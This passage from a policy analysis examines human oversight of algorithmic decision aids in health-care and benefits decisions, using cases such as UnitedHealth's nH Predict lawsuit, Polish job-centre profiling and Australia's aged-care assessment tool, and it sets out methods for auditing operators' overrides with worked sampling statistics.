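UnitedHealth denies using the software to refuse care. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria, and that it judges clinicians on many aspects of their work. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target came from company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. naviHealth calls nH Predict a "care-support tool".

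This reply accepts that the target existed. Even if managers never applied it to any one patient, a case manager can meet a target for total days only through decisions about individual patients. Still, the evidence of how hard managers pressed staff to meet it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, whose experiences may have been worse than their colleagues'.

The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. They allege that the companies used targets and discipline to limit "their employees' discretion to deviate" from the software, according to WSFL-TV's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*. They also allege an error rate of 90 per cent, a figure that has been widely repeated. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2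 per cent of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, whose results would be very limited evidence about the other 998 patients, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims but let two based on the insurance contract continue. UnitedHealthcare's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the families say that software, nH Predict, did. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the companies to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this kind of care. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers documents about whether the designers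 meant nH Predict to replace physicians, but it lets the companies withhold the source code and data. So the court considered how managers treated staff more relevant to the contract claims than the software's formula.

The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for rehabilitation and similar care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the families' case, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and their effects cannot be separated using the denial rate alone.

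No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let the companies amend their defence, gave the families' experts more time and invited proposals to extend other deadlines. Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September, so the earlier dates have probably slipped. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar lawsuit. naviHealth was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

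### Profiling in Polish job centres

Staff may rarely use an override even without a numerical target, as Poland's job centres show. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three categories, using registration data and their interview answers. The category determined which kinds of help a person could get, and people in the third category, rated furthest from work, could get very little. Staff could change the category if they disagreed with it.

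Staff in Poland overrode the computer's result in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, and its academic partners. The rate among Swedish caseworkers was 13.5 per cent. Critics suggested that the Polish staff had too little time to question the result, feared trouble with supervisors or believed that the computer was objective.

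The low rate seems unlikely to mean that the Polish categories were nearly always right, because they came from a short questionnaire and a person's prospects of work are hard to predict. The rate also leaves out any staff who changed an interview answer to get a different category. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified the data that job centres could collect. The government abolished profiling the following year.

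### How much managers matter

The best evidence from American benefits offices suggests that a good manager improves the service considerably, so the naviHealth case is not a reason for supervisors to leave staff alone. James (2024), in *The Effect of Managers on Public Service Provision*, examined 30 million decisions that caseworkers in Texas made between 2018 and 2023 on health cover, food assistance and cash benefits. Each manager supervised about 11 caseworkers. Teams received similar work because claims came from the same statewide queues. James could also compare a caseworker's results under different managers when the caseworker or the manager moved.

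Managers accounted for 8 to 10 per cent of the variation between caseworkers in how many cases they decided, how many they approved and how often they wrongly refused someone. Teams under managers at the 90th percentile for speed decided 31 per cent more cases than those at the 10th percentile. James estimated that if the slowest quarter of managers worked as fast as those at the 75th percentile, the agency would decide 5.6 per cent more cases. That is about 1.5 million over the period, roughly the size of the backlog that left Texans waiting months for decisions in 2021 and 2022. A similar improvement among the least accurate quarter would raise the agency's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

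Teams that worked faster were no less accurate on average. James's finding does not show that caseworkers would stay accurate if their jobs depended on speed, so it does not by itself justify higher targets. The Texas managers trained caseworkers, answered questions and helped with unusual problems. They could not set pay or offer bonuses and had little influence over promotion or dismissal, so they had very few of naviHealth's means of applying pressure.

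The measure of wrongful refusals also misses people like Ruth. James counted a refusal as a probable mistake if the person applied again within three months and succeeded, so if Ruth gave up after her first refusal, her caseworker's record would show no error. The Texas caseworkers applied complicated rules themselves, and the study does not measure how managers affect the use of software recommendations.

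The study supports giving supervisors time to help with difficult claims. In Ruth's authority, a supervisor might discuss ten files a month with each operator, five of them overrides and five of them refusals that he accepted despite contrary evidence in the notes. She should ask the same questions about both groups, such as which facts he checked and whether the score already included them. She should judge each decision on the evidence available to him that day, because some well-founded approvals will turn out badly. She can use an operator's override rate to decide where to look, but if it counts towards his appraisal, he will start adjusting his decisions to control the rate.

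### Colleagues reviewing the same case

Supervisors can't notice every difference between operators, and some supervisors habitually refuse claims themselves. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho tested peer review as another way to improve decisions. He ran the trial with the public health department for Seattle and King County, which randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to take part for more than four months. Pairs of inspectors visited the same restaurant, recorded violations separately and discussed why their answers differed. The department used the disagreements to choose subjects for weekly training sessions and to write guidance.

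Inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Ho then compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by staff in the peer review group and the comparison group. Peer review increased the number of violations recorded by 17 to 19 per cent and seemed to reduce the differences between inspectors. King County made peer review permanent.

The trial could not show that every additional violation was real, since paired inspectors can persuade each other to be too strict. Claims staff could do the same when reading a rule, so a benefits office would need to check some of the pairs' answers against good medical evidence. But the method transfers easily to a paper file. Two operators decide Ruth's claim without seeing each other's answer, and if one approves it because of the notes, the other learns what he missed. With 15 minutes to decide each file and 15 to discuss it, two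 files a week would take each operator an hour, or less than 3 per cent of a 37.5-hour week.

Checking by a separate quality team can achieve much less. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho and colleagues, 2019) studied the American board that hears appeals about veterans' benefits. For almost 15 years, staff lawyers reviewed a random 5 per cent of draft decisions before the judges issued them. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how many decisions veterans appealed against or how many a court overturned. Internal records suggested that this was because the board also used the programme to report its accuracy, and correcting more errors would have made that figure worse. The Seattle inspectors had no such reason to play down their disagreements.

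### Experiments with wrong and discriminatory advice

Training often begins with a warning about automation bias, but experiments have produced conflicting results about how common it is in public offices. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with samples of 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs. They received a performance prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it.

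Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias in any of the experiments. However, this comparison tests only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert. Someone who accepts bad advice from either source would not count as biased towards automation, but would still leave Ruth without care.

In the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat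 and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be true, but the third group were also civil servants, unlike the earlier participants, so the experiment can't establish the cause.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that human oversight did not prevent discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had some effect.

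A person who sees one application at a time may be unable to recognise discrimination. If a points rule gives low scores to women with fluctuating illnesses, each score can look plausible, and someone has to compare many claims to see the pattern. Operators need training to spot missing facts in a file, but their managers have to look for unfair patterns between groups.

In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's study, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness. The interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override the AI. More lectures on bias would not solve either problem.

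### Three different things to teach

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say it is not yet clear what training for oversight should contain or which skills it should develop, and they advise agencies to monitor whether their own training works. An agency can at least distinguish between knowing the aid's blind spots, having practiced on claims it gets wrong, and knowing the override rule. An operator may have one of these and lack another, and some failures have causes unrelated to training.

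| What the operator does with Ruth's claim | What would help |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the score of 2 already allows for her flares | Knowledge of what the scale leaves out |
| Knows about the gap but does not connect it with the assessor's notes | Practice on files where the recommendation is wrong |
| Believes she needs care but thinks he must have two medical reports | Instruction in the override rule |
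| Knows he may approve the claim but fears for his appraisal | A change in how his manager appraises him |

Each version of an aid has its own blind spots. Ruth's authority could give operators a single page that lists the five ratings, explains that they describe one day, and names the facts that reviewers have found missing, such as a relative who is about to stop helping. Software testers and the exceptions panel should add new gaps as they find them. Because the page can only contain known gaps, operators also have to learn to read the notes and check whether each important fact is covered by the list of inputs. If the aid uses a learned model, they also need to know what it predicts, which may be spending rather than need.

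Practice with software that makes mistakes can lead people to check its advice more. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting the software's advice. Their checking was still incomplete, and some people still followed false diagnoses. The experiment was small and did not involve benefits, but it suggests that seeing the software fail prompts checking that a verbal warning does not.

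Practice files should include plenty of correct recommendations, or operators will learn to override everything. Suppose an operator overrides 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. In a practice set of 100 claims, 30 of them with wrong recommendations, he makes 24 good overrides and 7 bad ones. If he then decides 1,000 real claims with the same skill, and only 30 have wrong recommendations, he again makes 24 good overrides but 97 bad ones, so most of his overrides are mistakes.

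The exercise should therefore teach operators to seek evidence before they act on a suspicion. If telephone calls and medical letters reduced an operator's mistaken overrides from 10 per cent of correct recommendations to 1 per cent, he would make about 10 in those 1,000 claims instead of 97. Trainers should also tell him how each practice claim turned out, since he will rarely learn this about the real claimants he refuses.

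Training on the override rule covers what operators may do once they have found a problem. They have to know which facts count, how much proof they need, when to award temporary care and who can decide if they cannot. Trainers can check this by giving ten operators the same file and asking which paragraph of the rule applies. If six approve Ruth's claim under the paragraph on changing needs and four escalate it because they think only a panel can approve it, the wording or the training needs work. Supervisors should take the same course, because a supervisor who wrongly believes that every override requires a consultant's report will soon undo what the operators have learned.

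### Assessors trained for an override they lost

A May 2025 workforce guide allowed Australia's aged care assessors to accept or adjust the results of the Integrated Assessment Tool, according to *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) by HelloCare, an aged care news site. The department withdrew most of that power the day before the new system began. HelloCare says organisations had to retrain staff in a rush, morale fell, and some assessors considered leaving.

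HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) quotes an anonymous clinician who approves assessments. She said an override option was promised at the training in May, but she now sees inaccurate answers affecting people's results and cannot change the outcome. The minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm relies on assessors' input and does not replace it. Both statements can be true, because an assessor can supply every answer and still be unable to change the result.

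Better training could help this clinician recognise an unsuitable funding level, explain it clearly and record her evidence, but it would not raise the person's funding while the department held that the law gave her no power over it. Such training may even add to the pressure to adjust answers, because staff get better at spotting wrong results but have no honest way to correct them. HelloCare also describes an assessor who said in an online group that they entered answers to get better results, recording what the person could not do and leaving out help from family. One anonymous post does not show how common this is. An agency should still settle what staff may decide before it trains them. If it later withdraws a power, it should tell staff how to handle cases in which they would have used it.

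### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that these policies can do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable. He examined 41 of them and concluded from the available research that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as noticing an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. An agency that would not let unreliable software refuse home care may be willing to buy it if an operator has to sign each refusal. When someone goes without care, the agency and the supplier can then blame the operator.

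UnitedHealth's defence relies on this kind of signature when it says that medical directors make the adverse decisions. That is a good defence if the directors read each file and apply Medicare's criteria. But if the former employees' account is typical, a physician's name made denials based on a target for discharge dates look like medical judgements.

Some evidence is less discouraging than Green's conclusion. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, and they had heard the original calls and could open the families' records. This suggests that oversight can work under some conditions, but an agency should not assume that its own office meets them. Taking staff out of the decision would not make a poor tool safe.

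Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval. This would shift the burden from the operators who encounter the software's mistakes to the people who choose the software.

Ruth's authority could run such a test before signing a contract. It would give operators past claims for which a careful medical review had established the right answer, along with the aid's recommendations, some of them wrong. Other operators would decide the same claims without the aid. Everyone would use the normal screens and work to the normal daily target, because a test that allowed an hour per claim would be a poor guide to how operators decide in an office that allows fifteen minutes. Before the test, the authority would decide what result would make it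 abandon the purchase.

The test needs enough wrong recommendations to estimate how often operators catch them. If operators catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent, provided the results do not come from just a few operators. A small authority may have to share the cost with others that want the same software. Operators will probably take more care when they know about the test, and the test cannot include errors that nobody has foreseen. If operators still miss most of the planted errors, the authority has good reason not to rely on them to catch other errors.

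## Checking whether discretion works

A test before purchase covers only one version of the aid and the errors its designers planted. Once Ruth's authority uses its points rule on real claims, the form will change, trained staff will leave, and claimants will have illnesses that the test didn't include. The authority then needs to check regularly how often its decisions are wrong, and whether operators are correcting the aid or making its results worse.

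1. Record the aid's output and the operator's decision separately.
2. Draw random samples both of claims where the operator followed the recommendation and of claims where he overrode it.
3. Have reviewers decide the sampled claims afresh, without seeing the output or the operator's decision.
4. Compare the results by operator and by group of claimants.
5. Where an error recurs, change the form, the rule or the model, and reopen the earlier claims that it affected.

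### Recording the output and the decision

The record should hold the software's recommendation, the version of the rule that produced it, the operator's decision, and the times of the recommendation and the decision. If the software stores only the final result, nobody can later count how often operators disagreed with its recommendations.

The Medical Republic reports that Australian officials could not tell a Senate hearing how many times assessment delegates had challenged the aged-care algorithm. The department regards the assessor's decision as a decision to run the algorithm, so a log of decisions would contain no disagreements about the funding level.

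An agency whose decision aid makes binding recommendations can still ask staff what result they would have chosen, and store the answer in a field that does not affect the claim. If staff would have chosen a higher level for 30 per cent of people with dementia but only 5 per cent of everyone else, the agency would know to have its clinicians review the dementia claims first. Staff may be more generous when their answer has no effect, so the agency should check these answers before relying on them.

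### Deciding the claims afresh

The authority has to sample accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Managers tend to check overrides because each one stands out in the log and has a reason attached, but such a check would miss Ruth's refusal, which followed the recommendation. The authority should draw the two samples separately, because overrides are rare and a single random sample would contain few of them.

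The reviewer should not know what the aid recommended, or she may defer to it as the operator did. With a points rule, she could work out the total from the five ratings, so she should see them only after she has read the notes, the medical letters and any record of telephone calls, and decided whether the claimant can live safely at home without help. Her batch should mix approvals with refusals, so that she cannot guess how each claim ended.

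A file review also misses whatever the assessor failed to ask. If nobody had asked Ruth about bad days, her file would describe a woman who copes fairly well, and a careful reviewer would confirm the refusal. For perhaps one claim in ten, the reviewer should telephone or visit the claimant. In Australia, about 24 per cent of assessments were done by telephone, according to The Medical Republic. An auditor there could revisit some people assessed by telephone and some assessed in other ways to check whether telephone assessments miss more.

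Critics of the Australian department say it never had clinicians decide cases afresh in this way. Senator David Pocock made the charge at a hearing reported in Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. The department's secretary, Blair Comley, could not confirm that clinicians had independently validated the final algorithm. He pointed to the clinicians on his staff and the assessments used in the design phase, and said public policy was moving from evaluating the finished product towards examining the steps along the way.

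Checking each step helps to locate a fault, but the result can be bad even when every step works as intended. Senator Pocock told the hearing about an older man with severely impaired sight who could reach the toilet because he knew his house well. The algorithm classified him as mobile and continent and gave him level 2. He could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking, and Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have chosen level 4. The answers about walking and continence were apparently accurate, so only someone looking at the whole result would notice the problem. A random sample is needed to estimate how many such people there are, because one example is not enough.

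### An audit of 400 refusals

Suppose an authority's decision aid recommends refusing 20,800 claims in a year. Operators accept 20,000 of these recommendations and override 800. The authority takes a random sample of 400 accepted refusals, and reviewers find that 20 of them, or 5 per cent, were wrong.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

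√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2.9 to 7.1 per cent. For 20,000 refusals, that means between 580 and 1,420 people wrongly went without care, with 1,000 as the best estimate.

The interval accounts for chance in the sampling but not for reviewers' mistakes, which matter a great deal when real errors are rare. Suppose only 8 of the 400 refusals were wrong. A reviewer who spotted all 8 but misjudged 3 per cent of the other 392 would also report about 20 errors, but about 12 of those refusals would have been correct. A second reviewer who has not seen the first reviewer's answers should therefore decide every claim on which the first disagreed with the operator, and a random selection of the rest. Rechecking only the disagreements would remove false alarms but leave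 missed errors undetected.

The authority can then estimate whether its operators' overrides do more good than harm. Suppose reviewers examine 200 of the 800 overrides and agree with 150 of them. The authority would then estimate that 600 of the year's overrides were good and 200 were bad. The aid would have wrongly refused about 1,600 people, and operators rescued 600 of them, or 38 per cent. If a wrongful refusal does 4 units of harm and a wrongful approval does 1, the overrides prevented 2,400 units and caused 200. Discretion therefore did much more good than harm in this office, although operators still missed most of the people the aid wrongly refused.

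### A separate sample for exceptional claimants

When the overall error rate is 5 per cent, the rate among people like Ruth can be much higher. If 3 per cent of refused claimants have a fluctuating illness, the sample of 400 will contain about 12 of them. Suppose 6 of those 12 refusals were wrong, along with 14 of the other 388. The error rate would be 50 per cent for people with fluctuating illnesses and 3.6 per cent for everyone else. But with only 12 files, the interval for the 50 per cent runs from about 21 to 79 per cent, so an official couldn't tell whether the problem is moderate or affects most refused claimants with such an illness.

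The authority should draw a separate sample of 100 refused claimants with fluctuating illnesses. If 50 of them had been wrongly refused, the interval would narrow to about 40 to 60 per cent.

The authority should weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all refusals, which gives 0.03 × 50 + 0.97 × 3.6, or 5 per cent, as before. It must not simply add the two samples together, which would give 70 errors in 500 files, or 14 per cent, because the combined sample contains far too many people with fluctuating illnesses.

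Staff can find most of these claimants by searching for diagnoses and for phrases such as "good days" in the notes. The search will miss anyone whose illness isn't recorded, and it works only for circumstances that the authority already knows to look for. Reviewers also need to keep checking the general sample, because it may include kinds of exception that nobody has identified yet.

### Comparing operators and groups

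Refusal rates alone are a poor way to compare operators or regions, because their claimants may differ. In 2024–25, under Australia's old system, assessors put about 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at level 4, and as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. The Medical Republic reports that a department official cited these figures to the Senate as a sign of inconsistency. He may well have been right, but reassessing a sample of cases from each jurisdiction would have shown whether assessors in those with higher rates were more generous or the people there were frailer.

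Error rates make a fairer comparison, but they are unreliable when each operator has only a few files. Suppose the 400 refusals came from 40 operators, ten from each, and every operator had the same true error rate of 5 per cent. By chance alone, three or four operators would have at least two errors in their ten files, an apparent error rate of at least 20 per cent. A manager who disciplined them would be punishing them for bad luck. A supervisor can still discuss the files with them, and sample more if she sees a pattern.

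Comparing groups of claimants raises the same difficulty. If reviewers find errors in 5 per cent of refusals for one group and 10 per cent for another, with 100 files from each, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 files from each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Before the audit begins, an authority that suspects unfairness towards a particular group should therefore plan a sample large enough to detect it.

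### Reading the override rate

The override rate is easy to calculate, so managers will probably watch it more than anything else, but it doesn't show how many of the aid's mistakes operators missed. For example, two offices might each decide 1,000 claims and correctly override ten recommendations, giving both an override rate of 1 per cent. If the aid made ten mistakes in the first office and 100 in the second, operators caught every mistake in the first but missed 90 in the second.

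A low override rate can mean that the aid is good, or that staff are too rushed, afraid or powerless to depart from its recommendations. Other records can help an authority tell these explanations apart.

| Why operators rarely override | Time on claims with contrary evidence | Reasons on record | Fresh review of accepted refusals | Test claims with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is nearly always right | Longer than on other claims | Specific facts | Few errors | Operators correct most of them |
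| They have no time to look | The same as on other claims | Stock phrases | More errors | Operators do not notice |
| They fear for their appraisals | Longer than on other claims | Doubts in the notes, but no override | More errors | Operators notice but accept the recommendation |
| They lack the authority | Varies | Escalations, or requests that supervisors turned down | More errors | Operators notice but cannot change the result |

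Staff can distort any one of these measures if it becomes a target. An operator who has to spend ten minutes on each file can leave it open without reading it, and one who has to give reasons can paste in reasons used before. Distorting all the measures together is much harder, particularly when reviewers choose which files to check.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the aid may be poor or operators may be giving way to persistent claimants. Changes in the rate are often more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 8 per cent to 2 per cent in the month after a new manager arrives, and the aid and the claimants have not changed, the authority should ask the operators why. A fall is an improvement if it happens because the form now asks about fluctuating illness.

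### Inserting test claims

An authority can directly measure how often operators catch an error under working conditions by planting claims whose right answer is known in advance. It writes a claim that clearly deserves approval, makes sure that the aid recommends refusal, and puts the claim in the normal queue. Airport security software sometimes tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting an image of a weapon onto the X-ray of an ordinary bag.

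The claims have to look real. The best source is an old claim that reviewers have found wrongly refused, with the name and other identifying details changed. A file like the one for the man with impaired sight would make a good test because every rating looks plausible and the problem is what the ratings leave out. As in training, some of the files should have correct recommendations.

The software must stop a test claim before it triggers a payment, a letter or a phone call to a stranger. Managers should tell staff that test claims exist, though not which they are, and should add time to the schedule so that real claimants do not wait longer. They should keep the results out of individual appraisals, or staff will start trying to spot the tests. Afterwards, someone other than the manager should ask staff who accepted a wrong recommendation whether they noticed the evidence against it.

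Five test claims a month give 60 a year. If operators catch 36 of them, the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 47 to 72 per cent. That is precise enough to show that operators miss a substantial share of these errors, but not to compare one operator with another. The authority should also run all its test claims through the software after each update, which takes minutes and shows whether an old fault has returned.

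A written test claim starts after the assessor's visit, so it cannot show whether the assessor asks the right questions, but a test with actors can. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial of the Australian tool in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people, according to The Medical Republic. The override function was available during the trial. Ruth's authority could brief an actor to seem well and mention her flares only if asked, then send ten assessors to see her and count how many found out about the flares.

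### What Australia's review figures can show

Most agencies already have one set of checked decisions, the ones that claimants asked them to review. By early June 2026 the Australian department had received 989 requests for review of decisions made with the assessment tool and had finalised 606, according to Liao.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
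| No legal standing | 102 |
| No outcome reported | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

Reviewers decided 224 of these requests on their merits and changed the result in 132, or 59 per cent. If withdrawn requests and those without legal standing are included, reviewers changed 132 of 541, or 24 per cent. Neither figure is the tool's error rate, though critics of the tool will quote the larger one and defenders the smaller.

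One reason is that the people who asked for a review were not a random sample. Suppose the tool assessed 100,000 people, and 400 of those who got a wrong result asked for a review. The tool could have been wrong about 2,000 people or 20,000, so the department could not tell from these 400 justified requests whether the error rate was 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

Many people who get a wrong result probably never challenge it. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that a system based on complaints puts an undue burden on older people, especially those who are vulnerable or lack the confidence and support to use a formal process. It also cites a survey with 2,451 responses from retirement village residents that found widespread confusion about eligibility and levels of support. People who don't know what level of support to expect are unlikely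 to notice a mistake.

HelloCare (2026) reports that the government has nevertheless cited the low rate of formal reviews as evidence in the debate over the tool. Fewer than one person in 100 probably asked for a review, since the department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, a pace of about 117,000 in seven months. But the rate would be low whether most people were content or most did not know they could object.

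The reviewers' decisions are also an imperfect measure of whether the tool was right. Because the formula probably binds reviewers as well as delegates, the 92 affirmed decisions may include some that a clinician would call wrong. Some of the 132 changed decisions probably resulted from an assessor recording a fact wrongly rather than from a fault in the algorithm. Since 29 June 2026, people have been able to send an assessment back to the assessor to correct a clear input error, according to SBS News. That should remove some of these cases from later review figures, so a fall in the reversal share after June would not by itself mean that the algorithm had improved.

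The share changed on review also rose as the backlog cleared. Between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026 the department received 414 requests and resolved two, according to a statement by the MP Anne Webster on Parliament Mallee (2026). By about March, reviewers had finalised 181 and changed 24, or 13 per cent. If the two sets of figures count changes in the same way, reviewers changed 108 of the next 425, or 25 per cent. Perhaps the department closed withdrawn and invalid requests first because they took the least work. If so, anyone who quoted the 13 per cent in March as a sign of the tool's accuracy would have been misled by the order in which officials handled the requests.

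Review requests rose from 170 in the whole of 2024–25, under the previous system, to 989 in about seven months. The rise is a good reason to investigate, although publicity about the tool may have caused part of it. The explanations for each changed decision are the most useful part of the review files. If 40 of the 132 changed decisions concerned the same question on the form, the department would know which question to examine first. SocialMag reports that the Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

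### From repeated overrides to a new rule

When operators keep overriding the aid for the same reason, the authority should consider changing the aid so that the correction no longer depends on which operator handles the claim. Australia took about seven months to announce its priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease.

Ruth's authority could review its override codes every quarter and look closely at any reason that operators have used, say, ten times. Reviewers should first decide a sample of those claims again from scratch, because operators can all make the same mistake. They should then find out where the error arose. If assessors recorded the wrong facts, the form or their training needs to change. If the facts were right and the score was wrong, the problem is in the rule or the model. If the notes contained the answer and operators didn't use it, giving them more time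 or a better screen may help more than a new rule.

Before adopting a change, the authority should test it on old claims. Suppose the change adds a question about how many days a month the claimant cannot get out of bed, and recommends approval for eight or more. Assessors would have to put this question to a sample of past claimants. If the change reversed 40 refusals and reviewers agreed with 34 of the reversals, the authority could weigh the 34 people who would get care they need against the six who would get care they don't need. It should also check whether claimants with steady needs would lose anything, particularly if the budget is fixed.

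A learned model needs more caution, because retraining it on operators' overrides would teach it which claimants operators noticed and any preference they had for people with persuasive relatives. Decisions by reviewers who did not see the model's output are better training data, though there are fewer of them.

Changing a rule does not help people already refused under it. According to Liao, Senator Ruston's bill would give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong. This would help people who suspect an error, but an agency that has found an error should still contact everyone the error may have affected.

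### Who should check and what to publish

A team inside the agency can do the monthly work if it does not report to the managers whose decisions it examines. Somebody outside the agency should be involved too, because staff can use quality reviews to report their own accuracy, as they did at the veterans' appeals board. Once a year, an external auditor could choose the sample, watch how reviewers hide the AI's output, and have independent clinicians decide some of the same claims. The software supplier should answer technical questions but not pick the files.

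Checking is harder when contractors do the assessments. In Australia, outside organisations carry them out under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The Ombudsman found that the department did not make sure these organisations met the quality-control requirements in their contracts, UA.News reports. An agency that leaves checking to its contractors has to verify that they do it, and should draw some samples itself. The ANAO has listed the assessment system as a possible audit topic, which does not commit it to an audit. Financial auditors would also need clinicians to judge whether a person had received the right level of care.

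The Inspector-General of Aged Care wants routine publication of clear data, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the programme is meeting its aims. For a decision aid, an agency should publish at least:

- the number of recommendations, decisions and overrides in each direction, with the recorded grounds;
- the error rates that reviewers found, with the sample sizes, the intervals and an account of the method;
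- the outcome of every review request, in categories that add up to the total;
- how long claimants waited for a decision, for a review and for the help itself;
- each change to the rule or model, with its date and the reason for it.

The categories should add up. In the Australian figures, 65 outcomes are missing, so the share of all finalised requests that led to a change could be anywhere from 22 to 33 per cent. Waiting times belong on the list because a correct decision can arrive too late. SBS News reported that John Wilson's family paid A$2,000 towards a ramp and a fall monitor while he waited for funding. He died in late April, three weeks before it came through. An audit of the funding level alone could have counted his case as a success.

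The agency should combine very small groups or withhold their results, since a table showing one refused claimant with a rare disease in a small town would identify her. It should not publish results for named operators.

### The cost, and what a small agency can do

The audit described above covers 700 files: 400 accepted refusals, 100 from people with fluctuating illnesses and 200 overrides. At half an hour each, they would take 350 hours. Reviewing a fifth of the files a second time would take another 70 hours, and 40 calls or visits at two hours each would take 80. The total is 500 hours, or about 13 weeks of one reviewer's time. If operators spend 15 minutes on each of the 20,800 recommended refusals, they work 5,200 hours, so the audit adds about a tenth. This estimate does not include test claims or the outside auditor's fee.

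Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many files, so narrowing the interval around the 5 per cent estimate from about 2 percentage points either side to 1 would require 1,600 files instead of 400. Most authorities would do better to spend the extra hours on a group that they suspect the rule fits badly.

An authority that refuses 300 claims a year cannot run this audit, but it does not need to. Somebody can review every override, since there will be few, and five randomly chosen refusals a month, which adds up to 60 refusals and 30 hours of reading a year. If the reviewer finds no errors in those 60, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, so the authority should not announce that its refusals are sound. But if the rule regularly fails one kind of claimant, the reviewer will probably see a few such cases within a year or two, and one clear example may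 prompt a search for others.

If data protection rules allow, small authorities can also exchange files, so that operators in one town decide claims from another without knowing the original result. This gives each authority independent reviewers at little cost. Authorities can share test claims if they use the same software, and pool their samples if they use the same rule. The cheapest check is to telephone ten refused claimants three months later and ask how they are managing. Ten calls are too few to estimate an error rate, but they might reach someone in Ruth's position.
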